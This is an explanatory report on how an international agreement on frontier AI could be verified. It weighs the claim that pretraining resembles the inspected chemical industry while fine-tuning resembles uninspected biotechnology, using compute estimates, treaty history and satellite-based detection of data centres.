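# Verifying frontier AI training and later model modification: the comparison with chemical and biological arms control

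## What does the comparison with chemistry and biology claim?

In arms control, verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others comply with it. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have relied on inspectors, cameras, seals and satellites for this. Researchers are now asking how to verify an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and one answer draws on a comparison with the chemical and biotechnology industries. Training a leading AI model from scratch takes a very large data centre, which makes it something like the chemical industry, where international inspectors visit plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Modifying a trained model can take very little computing power, which makes it more like biotechnology, where the Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but provides for no inspections. On this view, inspectors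 under an AI agreement should visit the large data centres.

### The life of a model

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The developer runs a vast body of data through the model, much of it text from the internet. A language model tries to predict each next word, and after each batch of attempts the training program slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve later predictions. The weights can be stored in a file. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a study of AI and international security by an OpenAI employee, points out that this file is fairly small, so someone could move or steal a model without much risk of detection.

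Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Its smallest form is fine-tuning, further training on a comparatively small dataset to change the model's behaviour or skills. In Hickey's military example, a model that can recognise objects after pretraining might learn to identify the movements of an adversary's missiles after fine-tuning on some satellite and sensor data. Larger forms include long reinforcement learning runs, in which the model repeatedly attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever succeeded.

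The developer can then deploy the model or release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between the two. Deployment makes a finished system available, with its tools and interface. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Release gives other people access to the model itself. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed-weight model only by sending requests to the developer's servers. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, whoever does it.

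Downstream modification is any change to a model after its original developer has trained it. Somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it or use it as a teacher for distillation, which means training another model (the student) on its outputs. Developers also often keep fine-tuning a model after deploying it, as Hickey notes, and frequent updates can make it hard to say whether a developer has made a new model or altered an old one.

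### Counting the work of training

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (a "floating-point operation"). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to estimate the total. The simpler one needs only the size of the model and the size of the dataset:

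**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it reads, often a word or part of a word. The factor of six arises because each weight requires about two operations per token to run the token through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, in which case only those weights count.

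PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Under the formula, its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the article's figure.

The other estimate comes from the hardware. It is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed they reached. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of close to 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Erben and colleagues put the model's training at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If we assume, for illustration, that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the run would have taken about 70 days. Because the two methods use different evidence, an outsider can compare their results, and Erben and colleagues list agreement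 between them as one possible check on what a developer declares.

Post-training can take far less compute than the original training. The research institute AllenAI post-trained that Llama model into one called Tülu 405B. One step, which taught the model to prefer more useful answers, took roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. Meta's cluster could do that in a little over a minute at the same assumed efficiency. The step raised the model's average test score only modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that steps that use this little compute can improve particular skills considerably. It was also only one step, and other post-training runs are far larger.

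Lawmakers and treaty drafters use these totals to set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why dual use makes verification hard

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. This is a modest aim, but it can still take a lot of effort. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) discusses the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. For thirteen years, a team of thirty Americans lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a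 plant in Utah.

The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for banned missiles, which have no civilian equivalent. Most of the equipment behind AI, however, is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. The same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors say that this changes what inspectors must determine, from whether a substance is present to whether a capability is dangerous, which is much more a matter of judgement.

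Hickey describes the difficulty using two terms from arms control scholarship. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell prohibited or military use of a technology from permitted or civilian use. When it is low, states need a great deal of information to notice a violation, which is the detection problem. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors will see more than they came to check and may learn military or commercial secrets unrelated to compliance, which is the disclosure problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a plant that may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

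Closer inspection makes violations easier to detect but discloses more sensitive information. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds both the detection problem and the disclosure problem in AI, because much of the equipment that could be used to break an agreement also has legitimate uses and holds sensitive information even when its owner is complying.

The detection problem is easier if the rule does not depend on purpose. If an agreement limits the size of training runs, inspectors need to establish how much computing took place, but not what it was for. Scher and Thiergart base much of their analysis on such a limit. They would prefer rules that tie development to a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe, but they think the science of AI safety is too immature for that, so they use pretraining compute as a proxy for risk.

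### The claim, step by step

With these terms in place, the two-part claim says that states can verify frontier pretraining much as they verify the chemical industry, while later modification resists verification much as biotechnology does. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Pretraining at the frontier needs large, scarce and visible facilities.
2. States have accepted inspection of such an industry before, in the case of chemicals.
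3. Later modification needs little, and the equipment for it is ordinary.
4. States have failed to verify such an industry before, in the case of biology.
5. So an agreement on AI should rest its verification on pretraining.

To "rest" on pretraining here means to put the main weight there. An agreement could still use other measures for later stages.

Measurements can establish what pretraining needs (1) and what modification needs (3) in a given year, but better chips or new training methods can change the answers. The treaty record shows what states accepted for chemical plants (2) and failed to achieve for biology (4), but the phrase "such an industry" also implies a similarity to AI that this record alone cannot establish. The chemical precedent helps only if data centres resemble chemical plants in the respects that made inspection acceptable. The biological failure is a warning about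 fine-tuning only if fine-tuning shares the causes of that failure.

Conclusion (5) is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the other four without the further premise that **control of pretraining limits what later stages can achieve**. Even if inspectors could count every large pretraining run in the world without error, the agreement would fail if a state could take a permitted model, or an old one that anybody can download, and use cheap post-training to give it the ability the agreement was meant to prevent. If later work can raise a pretrained model's abilities only slightly, however, monitoring pretraining limits what every later stage can produce, and it matters much less that nobody can monitor fine-tuning.

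Several researchers who favour monitoring training compute acknowledge its limits. Daley thinks it makes sense to verify large training runs in the near term, but he treats them as a warning indicator and not as a permanent proxy for capability. Scher and Thiergart allow that later agreements may have to cover inference or post-training. Erben and colleagues still regard training compute as the best measure available before deployment, but they report that its link with capability has weakened at the pretraining stage, partly because newer models gain ability by doing more computation while they answer. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's international report, says that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

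### Where the claim comes from

No single work appears to set out the whole argument. Its parts come from different authors, who were often making a different point.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the clearest case for premise 1. It gives five reasons to verify AI through its computing hardware: frontier AI requires compute, large amounts of compute are detectable, states can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies have it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

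In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspections, with the biological weapons treaty, which does not, and with several other agreements. They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification, but they do not match different stages of AI work to different treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, especially in how it involves industry.

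Hickey comes closest to dividing AI by stage. He asks how well an observer could tell civilian from military work at each stage of a model's development, and rates compute as the most promising input, though only "low/medium" in absolute terms. He argues that fine-tuning makes the distinction harder to draw, because it lets a state cheaply convert a civilian model to military use. But he adds that if an inspector could see a fine-tuning dataset, it would reveal more about its owner's purposes than the much larger and more general pretraining data. His historical model is the 1987 missile treaty, not the chemical or biological conventions. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier set of workshop proceedings, warned that hardware controls would probably be unable to prevent misuse, partly because of fine-tuning and open-source models.

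A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), partly anticipates the conclusion. Its commentary suggests that large data centres previously used for frontier training might need closer monitoring than others, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to monitor inference.

Daley's article comes closest to making the full comparison. He places frontier computing uneasily between missile silos, which are easy to see and to tell apart from civilian structures, and biotechnology, which is neither. He finds both resemblances in the training cluster, a conspicuous industrial plant that may serve commercial products and secret military programmes at the same time. The two-part claim replaces missiles with chemistry and applies the biological comparison to later model modification instead of training.

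*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on failures of coordination, uses different categories. It groups chemical and biological weapons together because their facilities can be observed and their civilian and military uses can be separated to some extent. It treats AI as a single technology that can't be divided into civilian and military parts and can't be observed because it is software. The two-part claim holds only if both groupings are wrong. AI training has to differ from later modification, and chemistry has to differ from biology in ways that explain why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not.

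## Why are chemical plants inspected and biological laboratories not?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) points out that this covers even agents invented after the treaty was negotiated. It adds that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a similar ban, though only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

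A drum of a given chemical looks the same whether its owner plans to make ink or mustard gas. The chemical treaty's negotiators kept purpose as the legal test, but they based inspections on things people can count, namely which chemicals a plant handles and how many tonnes of them.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs the inspections, using three lists of chemicals called schedules. According to UK government guidance (2016), their order roughly reflects commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 holds agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some peaceful uses, usually on a modest scale, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

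A plant that makes solvents or pesticides can fall under the treaty without handling any of the chemicals it lists. The treaty calls such a plant an "other chemical production facility", and the plant's equipment is what matters. According to the US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, governments want to know about these plants because they could also produce warfare agents or their ingredients.

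| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, sulfur mustard | Almost any, though research laboratories making under 100 grams are exempt | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, which incapacitates people; thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
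| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Many unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A plant must declare Schedule 2 chemicals at a tenth of the quantity that makes it subject to inspection, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, publishes the inspection thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 and for unlisted chemicals.

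Each government collects the figures from its own industry and sends them to the OPCW in The Hague. Reports on the past year are due by 31 March, and reports on planned work at scheduled sites are due before the year begins. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports that 69 states with something to declare for 2024 filed on time and another 21 filed late, Kuwait by a full year. Fewer states have sensitive sites. For 2026, 24 states declared planned activity at Schedule 1 facilities, and 37 expected activity at Schedule 2 or 3 plants.

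Inspectors then check a sample of the plants that governments have declared. According to the UK guidance, they aim to verify that a plant's declaration is accurate and that its work is consistent with the treaty. They look especially for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, and a plant can often show that it has none without revealing how it makes its products. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, plants handling Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals get five days' notice, and inspections last at most 24 hours. Schedule 2 plants get two days' notice, and inspectors can stay for up to four days.

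Inspectors rarely visit most plants. The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year, cut back during the pandemic, and planned 200 for each of 2024 and 2025. The treaty covers thousands of plants. If 4,000 of them qualified for inspection, 200 visits a year would reach each one about once every twenty years. A government cheating at a declared plant would risk being chosen for inspection, but it wouldn't face permanent inspectors at the gate like those at Votkinsk.

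The negotiators created the challenge inspection for undeclared sites. Any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. But the accused state can manage the inspectors' access. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of technology and arms control, explains that the state may lock documents in safes and cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

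No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one would be publicly accusing another state, perhaps based on intelligence it would rather keep secret, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The power to request one may still deter some cheating, but the absence of inspections doesn't show how much.

### What chemical inspection has achieved

The treaty's clearest success is disarmament. Costanzi reports that by July 2023 its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. This differed from checking industry because the members had admitted what they had and inspectors watched them destroy it.

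Syria is a harder case. It joined the treaty in 2013, after rockets filled with sarin killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and it gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of agents and ingredients. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 38 attacks and 1,444 deaths in the roughly ten months before Syria joined, and 311 attacks and 517 deaths after. Costanzi takes the fall in deaths as evidence that the treaty worked. But Ghouta accounts for most of the earlier deaths, so we can't tell much from the comparison about whether the typical attack became less deadly. It does fit his broader point, though, that Syria found it harder to kill on the scale of Ghouta once it had lost most of its arsenal.

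Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is on none of the schedules. (An appendix to Vaynman and Volpe's article mistakenly lists it in Schedule 3.) Syria could buy chlorine legally because people need it to treat water. Using it as a weapon broke the treaty, but the system for checking industry could not prevent this.

Syria had also withheld information. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff spent more than eleven years trying to resolve the gaps in Syria's first declaration, which was "neither accurate nor complete". They got better access only after the government fell in December 2024. In January 2026 they went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. Elsewhere on the site, more than a dozen large storage containers had been emptied.

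Chemical inspections can also miss small quantities. Costanzi lists three attacks on individuals with nerve agents between 2017 and 2020, in Malaysia, Britain and Russia. An assassin needs far less agent than counting tonnes could reveal. Each country's police and courts have to deal with such cases, but only 131 of the treaty's 193 members have reported passing all the basic laws it calls for.

Chemical verification is therefore a modest standard for AI verification to meet. It makes a large arsenal hard to keep and a large production programme risky to run through declared industry. It is much less effective against small amounts, common materials or a government prepared to lie for a decade.

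### Fifty years without biological inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspection system. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Vaynman and Volpe report that the drafters deliberately left out verification because it would have required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept.

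Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government began to expand its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it, and Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

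By then the treaty's members were looking at verification again. A group of government experts known as VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and studied 21 possible measures, from satellite imagery to continuous monitoring inside a facility. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, although some combinations might help. Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995, and by 2001 they had a long draft that provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

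The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. In December it asked the treaty's review conference to end the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned without a result. When it resumed in November 2002, the members agreed only to hold annual meetings. This probably explains why Vaynman and Volpe date the failure to 2002, while most accounts say 2001.

In December 2022 another review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including through compliance and verification measures. The conference hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. The group decides by consensus, and its December 2024 session ended without agreement. The treaty still has no inspectors, and its next review conference is due no later than 2027.

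### A theory that puts both technologies in the same box

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe have made the most systematic attempt to explain why states can verify limits on some technologies and not others. Their theory combines distinguishability and integration, both introduced earlier.

They judge *distinguishability* by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics**: whether the military version looks different. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks.
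- **Development pathways**: whether making it takes different equipment and methods.
- **Deployment patterns**: whether armed forces put it in different places or use it differently.
- **Conversion speed**: how quickly an owner could turn the civilian version into a weapon.

*Integration* has two attributes. One is the range of uses, and the other is the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies tend to spread. Vaynman and Volpe score integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Combining it with distinguishability gives four zones:

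| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | *Permissive zone.* Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range rockets since 1970. | *Detection constraint.* Agreement needs intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology. |
| **High integration** | *Disclosure constraint.* States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Example: warships. | *Dead zone.* Agreement needs intrusive inspections, and states can't tolerate them. Example: cyber weapons. |

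To test the theory, they tried to cover every kind of weapon or weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution. This gave them 24 technologies, which they split into 29 episodes because some changed zone over time. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, five are neutral, and one, biotechnology since 1953, gives it only "moderate" support.

They score chemical technology low on distinguishability because many plants could switch quickly from civilian products to warfare agents, and the products can look alike. Sarin and ethylene glycol, an ordinary industrial chemical, are both clear, odourless liquids. Biotechnology also scores low because the organisms are microscopic, drug companies use much the same equipment as weapons makers, and a scientist may do almost identical work for attack and defence. Both technologies score low on military integration,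 because the weapons belonged to small specialist units, and high on civilian integration, because the industries behind them spread throughout the economy.

Chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 receive the same scores, with low military integration and high civilian integration. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless put chemistry in the detection zone, where states can agree on intrusive inspections, and biotechnology in the dead zone, where they can't. A technology with these scores could go in either zone, depending on which kind of secret matters more. Elsewhere in the article, they assume that governments care most about military secrets. On that assumption alone, biotechnology would belong in the detection zone beside chemistry, and the failure to agree on inspections would count against the theory.

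### The industry explanation

In the appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by looking at what industry stood to lose. By the 1990s, chemical manufacturing was a mature business with few secrets that would have given a competitor a significant advantage. Many governments already inspected chemical plants and required detailed reports from them, because accidents can poison people nearby. The companies disliked the prospect of international inspectors, but governments persuaded them to accept it, and industry representatives helped write the rules that protect trade secrets.

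Biotechnology companies had more trade secrets to protect than chemical companies did, and the industry campaigned against inspections. Scientists learned to genetically modify organisms in 1973, the first genetically engineered drug reached the US market in 1982, and there were more than 125 by 2000. A young company's value might lie in one strain or process, and a visitor could learn a lot about it in an afternoon.

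This is a plausible explanation for 2001, but it can't be the main reason the 1972 treaty lacked inspections, because genetic engineering was still a year away and there was hardly a biotechnology industry to object. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other factors mattered in the original treaty, particularly Soviet hostility to inspections. The Soviet Union also opposed inspections in the chemical talks until 1987, and serious work on inspecting civilian plants came after it changed its position. If diplomats had finished a chemical treaty in 1972, it might not have included inspections either.

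The point about regulation is also weaker than it looks, because drug makers were already used to regulators visiting their plants regularly and examining their records closely. The difference must lie mainly in the secrets, or in who would see them. An international team may include people from a competitor's country, while a national regulator works under national law.

Vaynman and Volpe also have no third case on which to test their industry explanation, which they developed for chemistry and biotechnology. No other episode among their 29 combines low distinguishability with low military and high civilian integration.

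### Did quantity make the difference?

Another explanation is that the weapons themselves differ. Armies need chemical agents by the tonne, but someone with a small sample of a pathogen and the right equipment can grow a large amount when needed and keep almost nothing in the meantime.

The details of the chemical treaty fit this explanation well, since almost every rule involves a quantity. A research laboratory can make up to 100 grams of a Schedule 1 agent a year without declaring it. Even the treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility, in the text that NACWC reproduces, excludes plants that could make less than a tonne. The chemical treaty therefore largely leaves out small laboratories too, which is tolerable because a small laboratory can't supply an army.

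No such threshold would work for biology. One high enough to exempt hospitals and universities would miss the seed stock for a weapons programme, and one low enough to catch the seed stock would require inspectors to visit a large share of the world's microbiology departments. The equipment has also become smaller. Around 2000, in an exercise called Project Bacchus, a US defence agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a plant in Nevada that produced a harmless substitute for anthrax. The negotiators of the protocol faced the same problem. According to an account of the talks quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, suitable equipment had spread to "almost every corner of the world".

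Unlike the industry explanation, the small scale of biology applies to 1972 as well as 2001, but it doesn't explain everything. Although it means inspectors could never rule out a violation, regular inspections might well have turned up evidence of the largest one on record. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and had factories that could produce anthrax by the tonne. An army that wants biological weapons ready for war also needs stockpiles, filling lines and bombs or missiles, all of which take up space.

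### Or was it politics?

Some reasons for the difference have little to do with technology. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and American officials saw little military use for them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that this led Washington to assume that Moscow had little incentive to cheat, so a treaty without inspections seemed good enough. The Soviet leadership, however, had concluded that biological weapons were militarily useful. In the chemical weapons talks, by contrast, Western governments insisted on inspections from the start. Chemical weapons had killed soldiers in living memory, and they did so again in the Iran–Iraq war during the talks.

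By 2001, the American objections were broader. Officials said that the draft protocol would not catch cheats, would put confidential business information at risk, and would endanger biodefence, the research that governments carry out to protect people from biological attack. This research can involve making small amounts of the agents a country fears, and the results show where its defences are weak. Chemical defence raises a milder version of this problem, and states already report on their chemical defence programmes. Britain, for instance, sent the OPCW an account of its programme in April 2025 (UK government, 2025).

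Biodefence also bears on Vaynman and Volpe's scores. They note that armed forces came to use biotechnology for medicine, materials, energy and electronics, but they count this under civilian integration. If they counted it as military, biotechnology would score high on both sides and fall in the dead zone, and its lack of inspections would need no special explanation. But armed forces also use chemicals for fuel, explosives and many other purposes, and Vaynman and Volpe leave those uses out of chemistry's military score. Counting such uses as military for both technologies would raise both scores, which would again leave unexplained why chemical plants are inspected and biological laboratories are not.

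Export controls caused a separate dispute. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal group of states, has coordinated restrictions on exports that could help a country make chemical or biological weapons. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen these restrictions, and the United States feared that it would. Such a dispute could have blocked an agreement on almost any technology, so it is not evidence about whether inspectors could have verified compliance.

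Politics best explains the timing. A Soviet change of position in 1987 made chemical inspections possible, and an American decision in 2001 ended the biological talks. But politics alone can't explain why the VEREX experts, who were asking a technical question after the Cold War, still couldn't identify any single measure that would work. A friendlier American government might have got a protocol through in 2001, but it would have been weaker than the chemical treaty. Quantity best explains that weakness, and commercial secrecy helps explain why governments were unwilling to give up much for such a protocol.

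### What makes an activity like chemistry

Chemical plants tend to be large, but there are thousands of them, and Vaynman and Volpe stress that an observer outside the fence often can't tell what a plant is making. The plants are inspected anyway, so an activity doesn't have to be concentrated in a few places or visible from space to be inspected as chemistry is, though both would help.

Inspection needs a quantity that separates dangerous activity from ordinary activity and that owners can report and inspectors can check. It must also be impossible to start below a threshold set on that quantity and grow a prohibited capability without crossing it. Amounts of chemicals meet these conditions, but amounts of germs do not. For AI, the obvious candidate is the compute used in training, but a finished model is easy to copy, which makes it more like a culture of germs.

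Inspectors also need to be able to **check compliance without learning the owner's valuable secrets**. At chemical plants, they can look for traces of listed agents without examining the company's processes. This was easier because the industry was mature and had fewer secrets to steal. In this respect, frontier AI developers look more like the biotechnology companies of the 1990s than the chemical companies of the 1980s, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone.

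Finally, a facility's size and visibility can make it easier to inspect, but **governments still have to want the inspections**. They feared chemical weapons and wanted inspections for them. They did without inspections for biological weapons, which the United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union had little reason to build.

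## How visible is a frontier pretraining run?

The two-part claim assumes that frontier pretraining needs large, scarce and visible facilities. Inspectors would need to know whether such a facility exists, how much computing it has done, and whether any of that computing went into a prohibited run. Satellite images can help them find the facility but can't show whether it is training a model, and most methods for identifying a training run are still proposals.

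### How large a run is

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirteen times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at around 10²⁵ FLOP. There seem to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the 5 × 10²⁶ figure is only an illustration.

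Assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then:

**chips needed = training compute ÷ (useful speed per chip × length of run)**

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

The site would draw roughly 220 megawatts (MW), assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Epoch estimates in its *Methodology* that data centres typically cost $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which would put the cost of the site at about $6.5 billion.

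The chips also need fast connections, because they train a single model together and must keep exchanging updates to its weights. Developers therefore prefer to put them on one campus, although training across several sites is getting easier.

A developer could use fewer chips and less power by training for longer and using 8-bit numbers. Epoch believes that most frontier runs already use 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's peak speed. At 40 per cent of that higher peak, a 200-day run would need about 36,000 chips and 54 MW. That is still an industrial site, but far smaller than the largest in the world.

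### Who has that much computing

By late 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Their computing equipment could draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts. The table gives Epoch's estimates for the five largest and for a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch expresses computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch's figures, assuming that other chips train as efficiently as H100s.

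| Site | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.8 | 10 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.3 | 18 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.8 | 14 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.9 | 19 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.8 | 19 |
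| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 | 179 |

These sites are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch's ranking of 6 November placed New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at only 946 MW.

Epoch AI's list covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, and sites under 100 MW are the hardest to find. Developers may also train models at sites they don't own. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a rival developer. Such rental arrangements are often secret.

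The supply of chips is more concentrated than the sites. TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and Wasil and colleagues add that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the latest generation. China is building a separate supply, but Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US export controls, calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia.

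However, a supplier can be far smaller than Nvidia and still make enough chips to break an agreement. Horinger, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has about a twentieth of the capacity of Colossus 2 but could complete the example run in six months.

### Finding a hidden site

Epoch usually starts with company announcements, news reports or local gossip on social media. Its researchers then search satellite images for a large building with cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation beside it. Local permits often help because American authorities regulate diesel generators, which pollute the air.

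Epoch's researchers can estimate how much heat a data centre's cooling equipment removes, and so how much power the computers use, from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The flow rate in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. Epoch says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

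These methods also work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first building's opening to June 2025, when the structure was complete and coloured streaks in a satellite image suggested the fans were turning. In March 2026 the researchers saw water vapour above that building's towers. Another building had no vapour and still had a crane over it, so they concluded it wasn't yet fully operational. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

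But Huawei wasn't trying to hide anything, and construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. Even without concealment, Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of its chips.

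This is why Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods. They point out that hiding a site creates other risks for the owner. For example, few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and somebody at one of them might reveal the project.

Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips instead of buildings. Inspectors would record the chips at the factory, or at the data centres that already hold them, and use cameras and repeat visits to check that the chips stayed where their owners said they were. A government could also look for unexplained imports in customs records, or for large payments to chip makers. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could use a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could have produced.

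The difficulty is the stock of chips already sold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026. The example run needs about 1 per cent of that, so a chip register could be 99 per cent complete and still leave out enough chips for a frontier run.

Even so, the comparison with chemical arms control is strongest for pretraining. AI training inspectors may have an advantage over chemical weapons inspectors, because a large AI data centre is easier to recognise from outside than a chemical weapons plant, and AI chips come from very few factories.

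### Measuring how much it computed

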